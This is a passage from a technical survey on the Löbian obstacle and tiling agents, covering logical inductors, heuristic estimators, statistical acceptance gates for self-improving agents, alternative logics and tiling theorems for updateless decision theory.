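In equation 7.22 of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff guessed at how trust might look between agents that use probabilities. They suggested that a parent who learns that its successor assigns probability p to φ should assign φ the same probability.

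Taken literally, this goes wrong for sentences about the successor. Let φ be "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". A reasoner told today that the price will be exactly 50 cents should conclude that φ is false and give it probability 0, not 50 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues use the soft switch to avoid this problem. A logical inductor told only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents gives φ a probability of roughly 50 per cent, because it cannot tell on which side the price will fall.

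Something close to the old formula can be recovered in this way. A more general theorem in the paper says that for a weight w between 0 and 1, computed from the prices on the later day,

Eₙ([φₙ] × w) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) × w).

Let w be a soft switch that is on only when the later probability is between 0.70 and 0.71. The right side then lies between 0.70 and 0.71 times the expected value of w. So if the inductor learns that its later probability will be in that range, its present probability is in that range too, up to the vanishing error. The theorem does not cover a successor, because it relates an inductor to itself on a later day, whereas the 2013 formula was about two agents.

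Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it does not involve a proof of □φ → φ. A logical inductor instead has a degree of belief in the corresponding claim about its own later prices, without proving it. Löb's argument also does not turn that belief into a belief in every φ. The argument needs a sentence L that expresses "if L has a proof, then φ", and the nearest equivalent for prices is "if L's price today is at least p, then φ".

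Let φ be 1 + 2 = 5. Since φ is false, L now amounts to "my price today is below p", which is the liar sentence again, and its price tends to p. Löb's proof derives L at line 10 and then uses the fact that L has a proof. Here the price of L is so close to p that the inductor cannot determine whether the condition in L holds. So it never becomes sure both of L and of its own confidence in L, and the price of φ stays near 0.

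### What the theorems leave out

The logical induction criterion guarantees properties of beliefs only in the limit, not on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore contradict itself and distrust itself completely for its first billion days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of a dollar if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof and, in parallel, watching for a price after the named day that falls outside the margin. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below a dollar, so such a price eventually appears if the margin is small enough. Since no program can decide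 in general what PA proves, no program can name these days for every φ and every margin.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. It runs through all programs in turn and finds each day's prices by trying lists of fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run but which resembles many practical ones. They left open whether a market of simple traders in a narrow field would work well.

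Finally, a logical inductor only assigns probabilities to logical sentences. It does not choose actions or which questions to work on. If you want to know about Goldbach's conjecture, you cannot direct the algorithm's effort to it.

### From self-trust to a tiling agent

Under favourable assumptions, a parent that believes what a logical inductor believes would hand a decision to its later self. Suppose there are a few possible actions, and each action a has a definite utility Uₐ between 0 and 1 that nobody has yet calculated. On day f(n) the later self estimates the utilities and puts nearly all its weight on the action with the highest estimate, using a rule that varies continuously with the prices.

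- By the weighted theorem, the parent's expectation of the utility that its later self will achieve equals its expectation of what the later self will estimate for the action it picks.
- The later self picks nearly the highest estimate, so its estimate for that action is at least its estimate for any particular action b, less a small margin.
- The parent's expectation of the later estimate for b is its own present estimate for b.

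So the parent expects the later self's choice to do at least about as well as any action the parent could choose now. The parent reaches this conclusion without predicting which action the later self will take, as the Vingean principle requires.

For example, suppose a safe action is worth 0.5, and the parent thinks there is a 3/8 chance that its later self will value a risky action at 0.9 and a 5/8 chance that it will value it at 0.1. The parent's own estimate for the risky action is therefore 0.4, so if it had to act now it would choose the safe one. The later self would take the risk only if its estimate was 0.9, so leaving the decision to the later self is worth 3/8 × 0.9 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.65.

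The weak point is the assumption that each action has a definite utility. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so when it asks what utility any other action would give, it is asking what follows from a false statement, and in logic a false statement implies everything. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that a logical inductor would answer such questions sensibly, since it has beliefs about a false statement before anyone refutes it, but they had not proved that it would.

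One could use the expected utility given that the agent takes the action, which is the expected value of "utility if the action is taken, 0 otherwise" divided by the probability of the action. Dividing by a tiny probability magnifies errors. If the probability is 0.001 and the inductor's error in the expected value is also 0.001, the result can be wrong by as much as 1, the whole range of utility. The self-trust theorem has the same weakness, because when the inductor assigns almost no probability to being confident later, both sides of the inequality are close to 0 and it gives almost no information.

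The theorems also hold only in the limit of an infinite sequence of decisions, so the error on any given decision can be large. In a line of agents that each hand over to the next, the errors add up, and the theorems do not guarantee that their sum is finite.

In 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor published two attempts to build tiling agents on logical induction. Neither led to a general tiling theorem. Demski credits his colleague Sam Eisenstat with a limited result in this direction.

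### Heuristic estimators

Christiano later took a different approach with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The paper's heuristic estimators take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments, which may fall well short of proofs, and return a best guess. A logical inductor, by contrast, finds patterns itself by running every possible trader.

About 7.2 per cent of whole numbers near a million are prime. Suppose an estimator has to give the chance that a randomly chosen number n of this size and n + 2 are both prime. With no reason to think that the two events are connected, it should multiply the probabilities, which gives 0.52 per cent. This default is called the presumption of independence. An argument may then show a connection. Since n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, the estimate doubles to 1.05 per cent. A similar argument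 about division by 3 lowers it to 0.79 per cent.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that an estimator should have, including the presumption of independence. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. For every proof that a quantity is at least 0, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate from falling below 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues had an algorithm that met their own criterion.

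The question of self-trust returns in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). An estimate is itself the output of a computation, so an estimator can estimate its own estimates. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from the set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The paper proposes a property called iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

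In the example, an estimator that has considered only the density of the primes should expect its better-informed estimate to be 0.52 per cent, although that estimate will turn out to be 0.79 per cent. If it expected a higher figure, it should already have raised its guess. A logical inductor satisfies the corresponding equation between its present and later expectations, but only approximately and in the limit. Iterated estimation requires exact equality for every quantity and every set of arguments.

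The paper adds a property called error orthogonality, modelled on a stronger law of ordinary probability. Roughly, the error in a better-informed estimate should not be correlated with any other estimate made from the same arguments, because the estimator could use such a correlation to correct itself.

Both properties concern only how an estimator's guesses fit together. An estimator that answered 0 to every question would satisfy both, so it also needs properties that tie its estimates to the truth, such as respect for proofs. The logical induction criterion ties estimates to the truth through the deductive process, which determines what the traders' shares are worth.

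## Disputes over whether the obstacle was ever a real one

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators reason without certainty, but their designers still wanted reasoners that could trust their own later judgements. Some readers of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper doubted that anyone needed to solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had written in the paper that they did not plan to build an AI that proves theorems before it acts, so the dispute was about whether the difficulty would remain for agents that did not rely on proofs.

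### Do useful agents need proofs?

In online discussions in 2013, critics argued roughly as follows.

1. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, so it constrains an agent only if the agent acts on such proofs.
2. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without formal proofs. They adopt new habits of thought and better tools, and no theorem stops them.
3. An AI can use the same kind of inductive reasoning.
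4. So nobody has to overcome the obstacle to build a useful self-improving AI.

Defenders of MIRI's work agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but they doubted that such reasoning is good enough for an agent that edits its own program. A mistake about a change to the way the agent makes decisions may harm every later decision, while a mistake about how it would act in one situation affects only that situation. One defender imagined an emulation of a human brain that tries to improve itself through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. The defender expected that an emulation using careful human reasoning would either lose its values or give up on most of the changes because it could not be sure enough of them. The defender knew of no remedy except formal proof.

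Suppose that one bad change is enough to ruin the agent and that errors are independent. To keep the total risk of a billion changes at 1 per cent, the risk of each must average about one in 100 billion.

The most persistent critic, who had worked on program verification, agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. He thought that if humans reason reliably without being hindered by Löb's theorem, some similar form of reasoning is probably safe enough for self-modification. The defender considered this possible but unlikely, and saw no reason to expect AI researchers to find a safe method by accident. Neither had evidence to settle the question. The critic complained that MIRI had produced no concrete example of the obstacle in a realistic system. The defender replied that nobody could yet describe a realistic general AI.

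The critic's second objection, which accepted the use of proofs, was that an agent chooses its own successors and so can choose ones that are easy to verify. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many classes, list every move between classes that the new program might cause, and check the resulting finite diagram. Or it could require a proof of safety with every proposed change.

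MIRI started by requiring a proof with every change, and this requirement leads to the obstacle. The designer can assume that whatever the program proves is true, but the program cannot assume this about its successor. The finite diagram avoids the difficulty for a successor that the agent can examine in detail, but not for the millionth successor, which a far more capable predecessor will design on principles the first agent does not know.

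Another participant imagined a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button, and the robot may rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. If the module works by proof, it can approve replacing a sorting routine with a faster one when it need only show that both give the same output. If it must show that the rewritten robot will never press the button, it has to trust the module's later approvals, and even this trivial edit runs into Löb's theorem.

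The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in 2014 that proofs about an uncertain environment are no more reliable than statistics. A proof about the world starts from axioms that describe it, and an agent gets those axioms from observation. This weakens the claim that proof can bring the risk of a change down to one in 100 billion, because an error in the axioms would be far more likely than that. But uncertainty does not exempt an agent from Löb's theorem. The agents that Fallenstein and Soares studied in 2014 prove statements about expected utility, and they still cannot in general accept their successors' proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that the original Gödel machine also allows for uncertainty through probabilistic models. They say the practical difficulty is getting a model and a proof for changes to a complex learning system.

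### Tests in place of proofs

One of the 2013 critics suggested that an agent could run its candidate successors in simulation instead of proving things about them. At the time, a defender of MIRI's work thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. Systems that edit their own prompts, tools and code arrived sooner, and they work much as the critic suggested. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), for example, searches through changes to its own code and uses test results to guide the search.

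The simplest rule is to accept any change that raises the score on a set of test tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this rule fails. Their agents could change the prompts, memory and workflow around a fixed language model. Each agent went through 30 rounds of proposed changes, with two models and three benchmarks covering questions that draw on several documents, reading with arithmetic, and programming. The researchers then tested the accepted changes on 300 tasks not used in those decisions.

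On average, 45.59 per cent of the changes accepted under the simple rule were not improvements. Small samples are noisy, and an agent tested repeatedly on the same tasks can overfit to them. Even so, the agents finished 8 to 36 points higher than they started, so the critics were right that a system can usefully improve itself without proving anything.

Wu and colleagues offer a guarantee in place of a proof. They measure an agent by its average score, between 0 and 1, on a fixed distribution of tasks. The designer picks a total error probability δ, such as 5 per cent, and the kth test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

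α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These allowances add up to δ over an endless series of tests, so the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score is at most δ. The tests need not be independent, but each must use evidence that the system did not use to choose the candidate.

The price is evidence. If a change really improves the average score by μ, one of their tests accepts it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of paired trials, each running the old and new versions on the same task, exceeds

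(2/μ²) × (√log(1/α_k) + √log(1/β))².

With δ = 5 per cent, an improvement of 5 points and a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, the first test needs about 9,500 pairs and the hundredth about 20,100.

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules on much smaller samples, drawn from a pool of 200 validation tasks. Their own rule, TRUST, accepts a change once there is enough evidence that it does not lower the score by 10 points or more, and each accepted change loosens the standard for the next. PACE, an earlier rule, limits the error in each test separately. The averages over five runs with one of the models on the multi-document questions were as follows:

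| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Largest fall from a peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 7.87 | 64.67% | 4.96 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two versions | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| PACE | 10.15 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 11.58 | 10% | 0.02 |

Across all six settings, one version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes and the other accepted three. Like the agents of 2013, these systems avoid harm mostly by rejecting changes, though they do so because they have too little data, not because of a theorem. TRUST had the highest score in four settings, and the simple rule beat it in the other two.

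TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. At the settings used, the guarantee is that on average at most 30 per cent of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. In the results, only 2.78 per cent of accepted changes were not improvements. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing the same tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the exact limit from data.

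By the formula above, a test that met the defenders' demand for one chance in 100 billion would need about 34,000 pairs to recognise a 5-point improvement, less than four times as many as the first test. So statistical tests can give very high confidence, which the defenders in 2013 had doubted. But a score between 0 and 1 cannot rise by 5 points a billion times. If a billion changes all raise it, the average rise is at most a billionth, and the formula then gives around 10²⁰ pairs per change. Tolerating small losses, as TRUST does, avoids the need for so many pairs, but many small losses can add up. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on updating medical prediction models had already studied this decline, known as bio-creep.

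An average score also hides rare disasters. Suppose a new version solves more tasks than the old one but deletes its user's files once in a million tasks. A test on 34,000 tasks has about a 3 per cent chance of including even one deletion, and a single deletion would barely change the average. The test also covers only the distribution of tasks that the designers sampled.

Wu and colleagues do not let the system change its evaluator, the code that issues certificates, or the record of the error budget. A change to any of these needs a separate argument. The certificate also compares only present scores, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorems covered everything that would happen afterwards.

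Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) describes SEA, a system that draws a similar boundary. SEA freezes the language model and changes only the choice among short strategy instructions and the harness of prompts, tools and step limits. To judge a harness edit, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It accepts the edit only if a cautious estimate of the gain is high enough after a deduction for how the edit itself changes the conditions under which the agent is judged. Each test uses up part of a fixed error budget. If the evidence is too weak, SEA keeps the old harness, possibly forever.

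SEA combines statistical results that other researchers had proved for learners that do not generate their own data. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees survive when the agent proposes the edits and the edits alter its data. On 52 software-repair tasks, SEA solved 28 with one base model and 34 with another, while control versions solved 24 and 29, with each figure coming from a single run. The live coding system left out the gate on harness edits because it took too long to run, so the gains do not appear to be evidence that the gate works.

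In all these designs, no generation has to trust the judgement of the next, because the same fixed gate decides on every change a successor proposes. The designs therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle, and the critics are right about systems of this type. They do not test the defenders' case, in which the agent eventually redesigns everything, including how it approves changes.

### Relying on a logic without asserting that it is sound

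In 2021 a new objection appeared, which held that the 2013 framework demands too much of its agents. It runs as follows.

1. An agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that what it proves is true of the world. Otherwise it would have no reason to act.
2. This assumption is about how formulas correspond to things in the world. The logic cannot describe that correspondence, so the agent cannot state the assumption in the logic, let alone prove it.
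3. Löb's theorem shows only that such a proof is missing. It gives the agent no reason to drop the assumption.
4. The assumption covers every proof in the logic, whoever found it. An agent can therefore trust another agent that reasons in the same logic.

The main reply was to ask what the agent would do differently. If its rule of action stays the same, the 2013 derivation still holds, because an assumption that A1's proofs don't use cannot help. If the assumption affects what A1 does, A1 is in effect reasoning in T+1. It can then trust an agent that relies on T, but not one that also relies on the assumption, as a successor with the same design as A1 would.

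The proposer answered that both agents could hold the assumption and still accept only proofs in T. That is enough for an assistant that only reports theorems, but a problem arises if A0 may also build agents. A1 built A0 relying on the assumption, without a proof in T that this was safe. If A0 may do the same, the soundness of T no longer guarantees that A0's actions are safe. A1 would also have to assume that T+1 is sound, and would then be reasoning in T+2.

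A designer could add a rule permitting any successor that accepts only proofs in T, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle excludes special rules of this kind for self-modification. The 2021 argument is best read as a case against that principle. Humans rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound, and anyone content for an AI to do the same has less reason to worry about Löb's theorem.

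### Weaker logics

Weaver's 2013 paper gives a precise way for an agent to rely on its theory without asserting its soundness. He adds to arithmetic a symbol J, where J(φ) means that φ is "assertible", or that a perfect justification for φ exists. J obeys counterparts of all three provability conditions, with the stronger axiom φ → J(φ), for every φ, in place of P1 and P3. Löb's theorem therefore applies to J as well.

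Weaver gives up two other principles. The first is J(φ) → φ, the counterpart of the soundness schema. He distrusts J(φ) → φ because accepting it means trusting all justifications at once, including any that use the principle itself. The second is the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for statements that contain J.

The liar paradox shows why both must be dropped. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but the axiom φ → J(φ) makes it assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false.

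- **With J(φ) → φ.** Since L is false, L is not assertible. But that is what L expresses, so L is also true.
- **With excluded middle.** If L is assertible, then L and its negation are both assertible, and so 0 = 1 is assertible. If L is not assertible, then L is true as well as false, and 0 = 1 follows again. Either way the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Without these principles, "L is false" yields only that L cannot fail to be assertible, and the argument stops there.

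The resulting theory proves that every one of its theorems is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theory still cannot prove that it is consistent. Weaver shows that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the theory proves no false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. Consistent axioms do not guarantee this, since PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent, but the theory built from it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

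Weaver then lets an agent act on J(φ) whenever it may act on φ. If the agent has proved that for every n there is a proof of φ(n), then each φ(n) is assertible. By another of his axioms, "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible too, so the agent may act on it. This is the principled rule he had been looking for. The rule also handles the machine that has proved "φ or □φ", since J(φ) follows in both cases.

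It does not yet allow one agent to approve another that acts. If A0 may act on J(φ), A1 learns only that J(φ) has a proof, and so obtains J(J(φ)). Each generation adds another J, just as each added another box in one of the failed fixes of 2013. Weaver's answer, in which all the agents use the same theory, relies on an endless sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each one greater than the next by 1. Agent 1 must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, and agent 2 must prove the same of its own action with κ₂. Whatever agent 2 proves is assertible, so agent 1 can add one J to agent 2's κ₂, which gives the κ₁ it needs.

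No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because a sequence that goes down by one forever would fall below 0. The theory is still consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of the equations. The agents also never prove that the goal will be reached, only that it is assertible an unspecified number of times over. Weaver thought an oddity like this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. He also mentioned the simpler option of restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 do this when they are prevented from rewriting the gate.

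Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives up one of the provability conditions. The usual logics of knowledge, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ, have counterparts of P1, P2 and P3 and also the truth axiom, Kφ → φ. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and together with the truth axiom it implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

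Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom and drops Kφ → KKφ, the counterpart of P3, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. In his system, an agent's beliefs are consistent but need not be true. In one version, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. He thinks this suits humans, who have incomplete evidence about the world and about themselves.

Dropping P3 is not enough, however. Let D be equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

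1. If the agent knows D, then D is true by the truth axiom, so the agent does not know D.
2. So the agent does not know D.
3. That is what D expresses, so the logic proves D.
4. By the counterpart of P1, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows D. This contradicts line 2.

The argument uses neither P2 nor P3. Ahrenbach constructs models to show that Löb's theorem fails in his logics, but those models need not contain sentences like D, even though he insists that a realistic agent must be able to form them. To allow D, his logic would have to give up either the truth axiom or the counterpart of P1 for knowledge. The argument does not apply to his logic's treatment of belief, because that treatment has no truth axiom.

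Agents that act on proofs in PA cannot follow Ahrenbach in rejecting P3. In a logic of knowledge, P3 is an axiom that one may accept or reject, but for proofs in PA it is a theorem of arithmetic. P3 fails only in theories much weaker than PA, such as some of Willard's.

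## Tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility

Weaver and Ahrenbach changed the logic, but another approach is to change the agents so that they weigh outcomes by probability and take the action with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried this in 2013, but in the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* they called their attempt "a very crude extension".

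### New information can overturn an estimate

In the register example, A1 reasons about every pair that A0 might write. If T is sound and proves that a pair earns the money, the pair earns it, whatever A0 has since learned and whatever made it consider that pair. An expected utility, however, can change with new information.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated the difference with a coin. An act pays 50 dollars if the coin landed heads and 10 dollars if it landed tails. If the chance of heads is 3/8, the act's expected value is 25 dollars. Doing nothing always pays 20 dollars, and A0 takes any suggested act whose expected value is above that. A1 can verify that every act A0 takes will pass this test. But if the source of the suggestions knows how the coin landed and suggests the act only after tails, A0 gets 10 dollars every time it acts. On average it earns 3/8 × 20 + 5/8 × 10 = 13.75 dollars,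 less than the 20 dollars it would earn by never acting.

The estimate of 25 dollars was correct. The mistake was to conclude that A0 does well when it takes the act, because A0 takes it only when the coin has landed tails. The 2013 proof method relies on the same inference, from a fact about each action to a conclusion about the cases where the successor performs it.

A0 can avoid the trap by recalculating with everything it knows when it acts. If it sees the coin, it takes the act after heads and the 20 dollars after tails, and earns 31.25 dollars on average. A1 can work this out in advance by averaging over what A0 might see, provided A0's estimate after tails matches the one A1 would make after seeing tails. But a successor also learns by thinking, and A1 cannot easily list in advance what A0 might think of. Even when the two agree on every estimate, A1 may not want A0 to act on its updated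 estimate, as a later example shows.

### Löb's theorem without certainty

In 2013 Armstrong removed one reason for pessimism. He found that Löb's proof breaks at the counterpart of P3 when "φ has a proof" is replaced by "φ has at least a certain probability". A system that gives φ a probability of at least 0.9 can be certain only that the probability is above 0.9 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

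Let L express "if my probability for L is at least 0.9, then φ". Because of the margin, the proof establishes only something like "if my probability for L is at least 0.901, then φ". This statement is weaker than L because its condition is harder to meet, so line 10 of the proof, which derives L, does not follow.

A counterexample with ⊥ for φ shows that no other proof would work either. The system is certain that its probability for "not ⊥" is above 0.99. If it is also certain that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, it is certain that its probability for ⊥ is below 0.01. It is therefore certain of "if my probability for ⊥ is at least 0.9, then ⊥", because it is certain that the condition is false. If Löb's theorem applied here, the system would be certain of ⊥, but it is certain of "not ⊥".

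PA cannot even prove that it does not prove ⊥. In the register example, an agent with such probabilities would be sure that a successor with the same probabilities will never come to think S(1, 1) likely, an assurance A1 could not get from T. This does not show that the agent would approve the successor. Showing that required specifying how the agent chooses and proving that this method leads the agent to keep using it.

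### Why Demski gave up on proofs

Demski told a reader of his 2024 research plan that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that look much less suspicious than the workarounds for Löb's theorem. He also regards maximising expected value as a better description of agents, and considers it a mistake to demand a logical proof of safety for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and then check what happens when those assumptions are only roughly true. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, but with Payor's lemma in place of Löb's theorem.

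The same reader had asked whether it would be easier to keep the top level of the system fixed and let everything below it become very capable, much as the self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 keep their gates fixed. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. On this view, the question of tiling remains even with a fixed gate.

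### Trust as not wanting to change the other

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another with respect to a particular set of possible modifications if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to make any of them to the other. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier moments trust its later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

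This is a weaker requirement than the 2013 agents had, where A1 needed a guarantee that A0 would do no harm. Under the new definition, an agent can trust a later self that it expects to do badly, as long as no available modification would do better. The definition also covers trust between humans and an AI. Humans trust an AI if they have no cause to wish it were built differently, and an AI trusts humans if it has no wish to interfere when they alter it or shut it down.

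In the formal version, a policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, where the observation includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to make certain choices elsewhere. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't force any choices. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. The effective policy, eff(π), replaces every self-modifying action in π with its counterpart and writes the forced choices directly into the policy, so it behaves outwardly just as π does.

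### Why the agents should not update

Updating on evidence saved A0 in the coin case, but it can also destroy trust, as counterfactual mugging shows. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, an agent that has updated sees only a loss of 10 dollars and refuses. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories of rational choice, both advise refusing. An agent that follows either would therefore want to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay. It does not trust its later self, even though the later self has the same goals and knows more.

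Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which he introduced in 2009, asks which choice the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. The original version, now called UDT 1.0, responds to observation o with the action a that maximises

E(u | my policy picks a at o),

where u is utility and the agent takes the expectation with its prior beliefs, before it has made the observation. This agent pays Omega. It also gets the first coin case right. Suppose it takes the act after heads. Then taking it after tails as well gives 25 dollars on average, and taking the safe 20 dollars after tails gives 31.25. Its choice after tails has no effect on what happens after heads, so it chooses exactly as if it had updated.

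UDT 1.0 can still fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on each of two turns. Between the turns, someone erases its memory of the first press and tells it that it is on its second turn. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability q to pressing red on the other turn, green has an expected value of 10(1 − q) dollars and red has an expected value of 5q dollars, so it presses red when q is above two thirds. Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once by its expected utility and so picks green for both turns.

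### Two short proofs

Any tiling theorem has to assume that the environment is fair in some sense, because an environment could punish agents that tile. Demski and colleagues start by assuming what they call policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an agent's expected utility can depend on whether it walks east, but not on whether it is written in Python.

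> **UDT 1.1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

For the proof, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, and applying eff again changes nothing. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that does not self-modify.

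Demski and colleagues did not find this very satisfying. A single calculation settles every choice the agent will ever make, so there is never a separate later decision for it to trust. A powerful agent also could not work this way, because it has to think afresh in each situation. The Vingean principle, that an agent should approve a successor without predicting its actions, plays no part.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, and it needs the policy coordination assumption to rule out traps like the two buttons. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its choices, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual choice in the same situation. An agent stuck on red violates the assumption, because pressing green both times is the better policy, yet switching to green on either turn alone looks worse.

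> **UDT 1.0, first version.** If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, no self-modifying action looks strictly better to UDT 1.0 than every action that leaves the agent unmodified.

1. Suppose that at some observation o the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every action that is not. Its actual policy then takes a self-modifying action at o.
2. By fairness, the effective version of that policy is just as good overall.
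3. By coordination, the action that the effective version takes at o looks at least as good as the actual one.
4. But the effective version takes no self-modifying actions, which contradicts line 1.

The agent's trust in itself comes almost entirely from the coordination assumption, which is that the agent thinks its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proof doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions.

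### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Their third theorem takes the decision rule into account. It assumes that each self-modifying action m, available at o, forces a single choice at one other observation o′, and that this choice is not a self-modification. Let V(a, a′) be the expected utility if the policy picks a at o and a′ at o′. The best pair is the one with the highest V among those in which a does not modify the agent. The proof uses four more assumptions.

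- **Fine-grained fairness.** Taking m is worth exactly as much as pretending to take m and making the forced choice at o′ anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent may not know what the best pair is. If it supposes that its choice at o′ will be the one from the best pair, "whatever that is", it must still expect at least as much utility as the best pair actually gives. (The argmax is the option at which a quantity is highest.)
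- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the choice UDT 1.0 makes at o′ is the one from the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that will be.

> **UDT 1.0, second version.** Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

1. By fine-grained fairness, the value of m is V(pretend m, forced choice).
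2. Pretending is not a self-modification, so this is at most the value of the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that is at most what the agent expects from its best unmodified action at o, on the supposition that its choice at o′ comes from the best pair.
4. By action coordination, it can replace that supposition with "UDT 1.0 makes the choice at o′".
5. It was already certain of this, so the supposition adds nothing. What remains is the value of its best unmodified action at o.

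This argument respects the Vingean principle, because the agent relies on the rule behind its later choice without working out the choice itself. An earlier version, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, needed the cruder assumption that learning one choice never changes which option is best for another. That rules out the button problem whatever the agent believes, since the agent does best by pressing the same button as its other self. The revised assumption allows the problem if the agent thinks its other self is unlikely enough to press red.

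### Where the weight rests

Faith in joint argmax is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. Suppose the agent's expected utility is 60 if it later goes left and 40 if it later goes right, so forcing itself to go left is worth 60. If it is unsure how its own later comparison will come out and thinks left and right equally likely, it expects 50 from leaving the choice to its later self, so it would rather force itself to go left.

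The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 60. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. An agent that overrates its future choices also satisfies the assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent is right to trust itself.

Demski and colleagues name other weaknesses. The assumptions use nested expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The reflective system of Christiano and his colleagues could supply these, but no program can compute it. The limit of one forced choice per modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax it but probably not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of permanently changing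 itself.

Fairness also excludes one of the main reasons a real system would have for rewriting itself, which is to think faster or with fewer resources. In the register example, A1 wanted to build A0 because A0 would run on a faster computer. In these theorems the agent's thinking takes no time and uses no resources, so a self-modification can help only by changing what the agent chooses.

Before these theorems existed, Demski wrote in a discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and that UDT's endorsement of itself was only a conjecture. A commenter thought the conjecture was probably false for evidential UDT, because an earlier version of the agent faces a different decision from a later one. Fine-grained fairness rules out this difficulty by assuming that forcing a choice has exactly the same value as making it. Anyone persuaded by the commenter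 should reject that assumption and the theorem that depends on it.

### The trouble with the prior

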